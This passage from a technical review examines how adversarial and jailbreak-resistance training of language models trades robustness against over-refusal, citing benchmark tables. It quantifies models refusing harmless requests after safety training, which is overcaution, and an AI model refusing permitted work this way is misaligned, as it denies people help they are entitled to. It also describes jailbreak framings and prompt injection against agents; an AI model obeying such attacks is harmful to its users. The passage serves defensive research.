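where the sign of $f(X)$ is the predicted class, $Y$ is the correct class, $X'$ is a permitted change to $X$, and $\phi$ is a loss that falls as its argument rises. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs. The second rewards giving the same answer after the worst change, whether or not that answer is correct, which makes it a close relative of consistency training with a search for the worst wrapper. The setting $\lambda$ controls the balance. In the stripe example, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the classifier that knows every stripe and a very small one to the classifier that always answers "positive".

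### Replies from separated classes and limited data

In both examples, the attacker changes which answer is best. A point that moves by $\epsilon$ can land in a stripe of the other class. In the first problem, with the numbers above, ordinary inputs with the same features as a typical attacked input are about 3.5 million times as likely to belong to the wrong class as to the right one. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that, under its definition, this attacker doesn't produce proper adversarial examples.

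Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart classes of real images are. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the two closest training images from different classes differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers in standard tests may change each pixel by at most 0.031. Classes in the other three datasets were also far enough apart, except for a few duplicate or noisy images.

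If every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and resist any change smaller than $r$ by choosing the class with the nearest member. After such a change, an input is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class.

This proves that a good classifier exists, but it doesn't show how to train one, since the rule requires knowing every possible member of each class. Yang and colleagues found that models trained with robust methods did much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current methods.

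Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, traced part of the accuracy loss to limited data. They assumed that the attacker's changes, such as swapping words for synonyms, never alter the correct answer. They showed that training on even correctly labelled attack examples can make a model worse on ordinary inputs.

Their smallest example also works with requests instead of numbers. Suppose a simple model scores how harmful a request is by adding a weight for a harmful aim and a weight for a fictional frame. The correct weights are 1 and 0, but the model starts with both at 0. It then trains on one attack, a harmful request presented as fiction, whose correct score is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this example. A training method that prefers small weights will choose 0.5 and 0.5.

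| Ordinary input | Correct score | Before training | After training | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Harmless story | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

If harmless stories are more than three times as common as plain harmful requests, the average error rises because the model has learned to treat fiction as partly harmful, even though its training example was labeled correctly. After one harmless story with a score of 0 is added, only the correct weights, 1 and 0, fit the training data, and the error disappears.

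Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced ordinary accuracy by less as the number of training images grew, which suggests that the loss might vanish with enough data. But in tests by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when images were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. Both findings could be right if the loss first grows and then shrinks as data increases, but neither shows what would happen with unlimited data.

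Raghunathan and colleagues also studied robust self-training, which trains a model on attack examples while keeping its predictions on a large unlabelled dataset close to those of an ordinarily trained model. They proved that this removes the loss of accuracy in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved both ordinary and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training alone.

### How the two sides apply to text

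A true paraphrase of a request calls for the same response as the original. A question about how to build a bomb is still harmful when it is framed as part of a thriller, and a novelist's request for a scene about a bomb squad is harmless however it is worded. A careful human reader could usually judge both correctly, so paraphrases alone don't force a conflict between robustness and helpfulness.

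Training methods don't always use true paraphrases, though. Many of XSTest's unsafe questions differ from safe ones by only a word or two, so similar wording can carry a very different meaning. Embedding perturbations are limited in numerical distance, but they can still change what a request means. If a perturbation moves a harmful request close to a harmless one, training teaches the model to refuse something very like the harmless request. This may be one reason methods that use perturbations, such as CAT and MixAT, cause so much over-refusal.

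Tsipras and colleagues also argue that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may get their accuracy from features that an attacker can change, and robust training stops models from relying on those features. This argument holds despite the objections to their example. Blunt phrasing and alarming words are such features. A model that can't rely on them must work out what the request is for, and it may not do that well.

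Some requests are ambiguous. Suppose 1,000 people ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and five of them want to hurt someone. If they all type the same words, a model given only those words must either refuse the 995 harmless people or answer the five who intend harm. No training method can teach the model to tell them apart, and an attacker can choose the ambiguous wording on purpose. The model can reduce the conflict by giving a partial answer, such as listing which products to keep apart without describing how to produce a gas.

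Ambiguity can't explain most of the losses on XSTest. A model can safely explain how to kill a Python process without knowing the user's intentions, and several models answered nearly all such questions before adversarial training. Ambiguity may matter more on OR-Bench and JailbreakBench, where some of the harmless prompts are borderline.

### Scores before and after training

The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that models answered before and after several kinds of training.

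| Training | Model | Harmless requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense refusals, 5/95 mix | GPT-3.5 Turbo | JailbreakBench | 97 | 78 |
| MixAT | Llama 3 8B | XSTest | 98 | 40 |
| MixAT | Zephyr 7B | XSTest | 98.8 | 74 |
| DAT | Llama 3 8B | XSTest | 66 | 46.4 |
| BCT | Gemini 2.5 Flash | XSTest and WildJailbreak | 93.8 | 75.5 |
| BCT | Gemma 3 27B | XSTest and WildJailbreak | 95 | 91 |
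| ACT | Gemma 3 27B | XSTest and WildJailbreak | 95 | 97 |
| CHASE | Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest | Not reported | 44.4 |

OPCT is missing because its developers reported no test of this kind for their jailbreak-trained models.

Scores are comparable only within a row. Untrained Llama 3 8B scored 98% on XSTest in *MIXAT* but 66% in the tests by Hu and colleagues, so comparing DAT's 46.4% with the 98% would make the drop look like 52 points instead of 20. Al Hasan and Biswas report an over-refusal rate of 4.2% for the same untrained model on XSTest, which supports the higher score. A different judge or system prompt could produce the 32-point gap between the two scores.

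Differences in the size of the loss suggest that much of it is avoidable. After BCT, Flash lost 18 points and Gemma 3 27B lost only 4 on the same harmless prompts, and a conflict built into the prompts would have affected both models. But Flash also ended up resisting more attacks, which may explain its larger loss. *MIXAT* provides better evidence, because its runs with three random seeds had the same worst-case ASR but very different XSTest scores. Two of the runs therefore reached that level of robustness without dropping to the lowest score.

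### What a comparison of 21 models can show

The near-zero correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance in the May 2026 audit by Al Hasan and Biswas ($r = -0.032$) might suggest that models don't have to trade helpfulness for safety. These are some of the audit's results on OR-Bench, in percent:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
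| Llama 3 8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so a model that refuses a lot isn't necessarily safe. Models from the same family tended to behave alike across generations. The two researchers attribute this to how the developers trained them after pretraining.

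We can't infer from a correlation across models what adversarial training does to any one model. For example, if four models have every combination of 5% and 25% for over-refusal and harmful compliance, the correlation between the two measures is zero. If safety training then adds 10 percentage points to each model's over-refusal and takes 4 off its harmful compliance, every model has traded helpfulness for safety, but the correlation is still zero because the differences between the models haven't changed.

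The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 21 models. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off is possible even across models. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since several models come from the same families.

The audit also measured responses to toxic prompts, but without an attacker rewording them. Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to almost none of those prompts, yet in ASGuard's tests, past-tense rewrites succeeded on 51% of harmful requests to an untreated model of the same name. The audit therefore shows that a helpful model can refuse harmful requests that haven't been reworded, but not that it can also resist jailbreaks.

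### Harmless tasks for agents

The effect of training on a single model is easier to see in studies of prompt injection, because He and colleagues tested the same models before and after training. They counted how many of 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing emails, an agent completed when it was not under attack. Before that training, Qwen3 4B completed 61.9% and Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2%.

The team trained the models on each set of attacks in two ways, by fine-tuning on saved actions and by reinforcement learning (RL) on the model's own attempts. Each cell gives the share of ordinary tasks completed, then the success rate of the strongest of three new attacks, both in percent.

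| Source of training attacks | Qwen, RL | Qwen, fine-tuning | Llama, RL | Llama, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 54.6 / 27.5 | 49.5 / 15.0 | 29.9 / 25.0 | 15.5 / 15.0 |
| PISmith | 60.8 / 47.5 | 53.6 / 12.5 | 25.8 / 27.5 | 16.5 / 20.0 |
| PIPETTE | 59.8 / 20.0 | 58.8 / 2.5 | 35.1 / 10.0 | 29.9 / 5.0 |

All 12 trained models completed fewer ordinary tasks than before training. In all six comparisons between the two methods, fine-tuning made the model more resistant and less useful than RL did. This apparent trade-off isn't fixed, because for the same model and method, PIPETTE's more varied attacks usually led to better resistance and more completed tasks than less varied attacks did.

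The team's own training method seems to have avoided the loss. With it, Qwen completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks and Llama 41.2%. Qwen's total rose by only three tasks and Llama's by one, so the gains are probably noise. Two larger models each completed one fewer task. The strongest attack against Llama succeeded on only 2.5% of test cases.

Standard RL gives the agent one score for a whole attempt, which doesn't show where it went wrong. PIPETTE adds a score for each token:

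$$r(y_j) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_j \mid H, z^{+}, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})}{p_\theta(y_j \mid H, z^{-}, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})}.$$

Here $H$ is everything the agent has read, including the attacker's hidden instruction. The added text $z^{+}$ is an instruction to ignore the hidden one, and $z^{-}$ is an instruction to obey it. A token that is more likely after $z^{+}$ than after $z^{-}$ gets a positive score. Training also rewards the agent for checking, in its reasoning, whether each planned action serves the user's task.

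These results may not carry over to jailbreaks. An agent under prompt injection still has a legitimate task to finish, so training can reward useful work on every attack example. A jailbreak request is harmful as a whole, so the right response is usually to refuse it. Even for prompt injection, training lowered task completion when attacks were present. With TAP as the attacker, Qwen3.6 27B completed the user's task in 97.5% of cases before training and 87.5% afterwards.

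### Training on personality statements

If harmful training prompts teach a model to refuse anything similar, leaving them out might avoid the problem. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) used LAT to train models on 66 short statements about personality instead of harmful requests. The models learned to agree with statements such as "I choose words with care" and to disagree with those that expressed bad traits.

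On Llama 3 8B, this cut GCG's success rate from 27% to 0% and PAIR's from 25% to 3%. The MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.4%, and the score on a test of school mathematics problems from 75.4% to 73.7%. The paper claims that performance fell by at most 0.9%, but its own table shows the MT-Bench score falling from 7.94 to 7.34.

The same paper reports that the model refused 97.3% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Le and colleagues present this as better calibration than LAT, which refused 99.6%. Their model answered about 27 of 1,000 prompts and the LAT model answered four. They give no figure for the model before training. As a rough comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model, refused 28.9% in ASGuard's tests.

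A later version of the method increased refusals less. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, trained Qwen3 8B only to disagree with statements of bad traits. Its refusals on the hard subset rose from 53% to 66%, compared with 99% after LAT. The share of prompts it answered therefore fell from 47% to 34%, a drop of more than a quarter. The researchers describe 66% as close to the original, but they acknowledge that the increase is a real drawback. The two papers used different base models, so the improved method may not be the only reason for the better result.

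LAT's over-refusal scores depend heavily on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues found almost no over-refusal on their own set of harmless requests, but the LAT models in the two personality papers refused nearly everything on OR-Bench's hard subset. The studies also used different training and judges, but a claim that a model is still useful means little unless the model was tested on difficult harmless prompts.

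### Training on ordinary instructions

A model can also learn to handle paraphrases without refusal training. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) wanted models to answer ordinary requests equally well however users word them. They found that rewordings that led to the worst answers tended to have activations further from those of the original request, although the correlation was modest (0.36).

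Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, therefore looks for the largest perturbation of the activations that leaves a good answer about as likely as before:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon,$$

where $J_0$ is the loss on the good answer without the perturbation and $J_\delta$ is the loss with it. The limit on the loss is meant to preserve the meaning of the request. The method then trains the model to give the good answer despite the perturbation, and mixes this with ordinary fine-tuning.

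The tests used ordinary requests with ten paraphrases each, with 100 requests for the first two models below and 40 for the third. A judge compared each model's answers with GPT-4's. Each cell gives the win rate in percent, first after ordinary fine-tuning and then after latent adversarial paraphrasing.

| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.06 / 12.56 | 15.39 / 15.48 | 1.44 / 1.99 |
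| Mistral 7B | 7.85 / 11.05 | 12.62 / 14.05 | 0.01 / 1.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.47 / 13.31 | 13.24 / 14.08 | 0.04 / 4.01 |

The worst answers improved on all three models. Llama 3 8B did slightly worse on the original wording, but the other two did better. Fu and Barez found that the average score across six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 59.9% to 60.4% on Llama 3 8B and fell from 58.7% to 58.4% on Mistral.

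This fits the argument that true paraphrases don't force a trade-off, but the gains are small and unstable. In another experiment in the paper, the method scored 4.98% on the worst wording with Llama 3 8B, compared with 1.99% in the main table. That difference is several times the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments also didn't include jailbreaks.

### Comparing the remedies

Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data has the strongest support. In the example with two weights, one harmless story was enough to stop the model from treating fiction as harmful. *WildTeaming at Scale* also found that such examples were needed in practice.

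The harmless training examples have to resemble the attacks in style. A model trained on past-tense attacks needs harmless questions about history, and one trained on persuasive attacks needs long, earnest, harmless requests. Ordinary instructions aren't a substitute, since CHASE included them and its model still refused more than half of XSTest's safe questions. Harmless examples may not fully prevent over-refusal either, since it also rose in the reasoning models that Fu and colleagues trained on both harmful and harmless prompts.

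A KL penalty on changes in the model's behaviour resembles robust self-training, which has been proved to work in a simple case. But the proof assumes that the unlabelled data represents the inputs the model will receive. DAT's penalty covered only ordinary conversations, which may be why it did not prevent the losses on XSTest. Applying the penalty to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would be a better test of the idea. Nobody would have to write answers for them, because the original model supplies the target. But the penalty also preserves the original model's mistakes, and Gemma 2 9B already refused 70.5% of OR-Bench's hard subset before this training.

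On-policy training corrects what the model currently does, so it can penalise unnecessary refusals, but only if the training data includes harmless prompts or the reward depends on finishing a useful task. The results from He and colleagues partly support this. Standard RL preserved more usefulness than fine-tuning in every comparison but left the models easier to attack, so part of its advantage may come from changing the model less. Their token-level method did better than both on Llama, but it also used reasoning checks, so the improvement can't be credited to on-policy training alone.

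The last remedy is calibration, which here means adjusting how readily a trained model refuses. Developers can scale an adapter up or down, as *MIXAT* did, or change the weight of a KL penalty. This takes little effort and keeps them from giving up accuracy on harmless requests for more caution than they want. But it mostly moves a model along the existing trade-off between robustness and accuracy, whereas better training data can improve that trade-off.

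To choose a setting, developers need to know how common harmless look-alikes are. As an invented example, suppose a service receives 1,000 jailbreak attempts and 20,000 harmless look-alikes a day, and that BCT's test results hold for these requests.

| Model | Extra jailbreaks stopped | Extra harmless requests refused | Refusals per jailbreak stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 518 | 3,660 | 7.1 |
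| Gemma 3 27B | 510 | 800 | 1.6 |

The two models stop almost the same number of jailbreaks, but Flash refuses more than four times as many additional harmless requests. A developer might accept seven unnecessary refusals in exchange for stopping one request for help with a biological weapon, but probably not for stopping one request for an insult.
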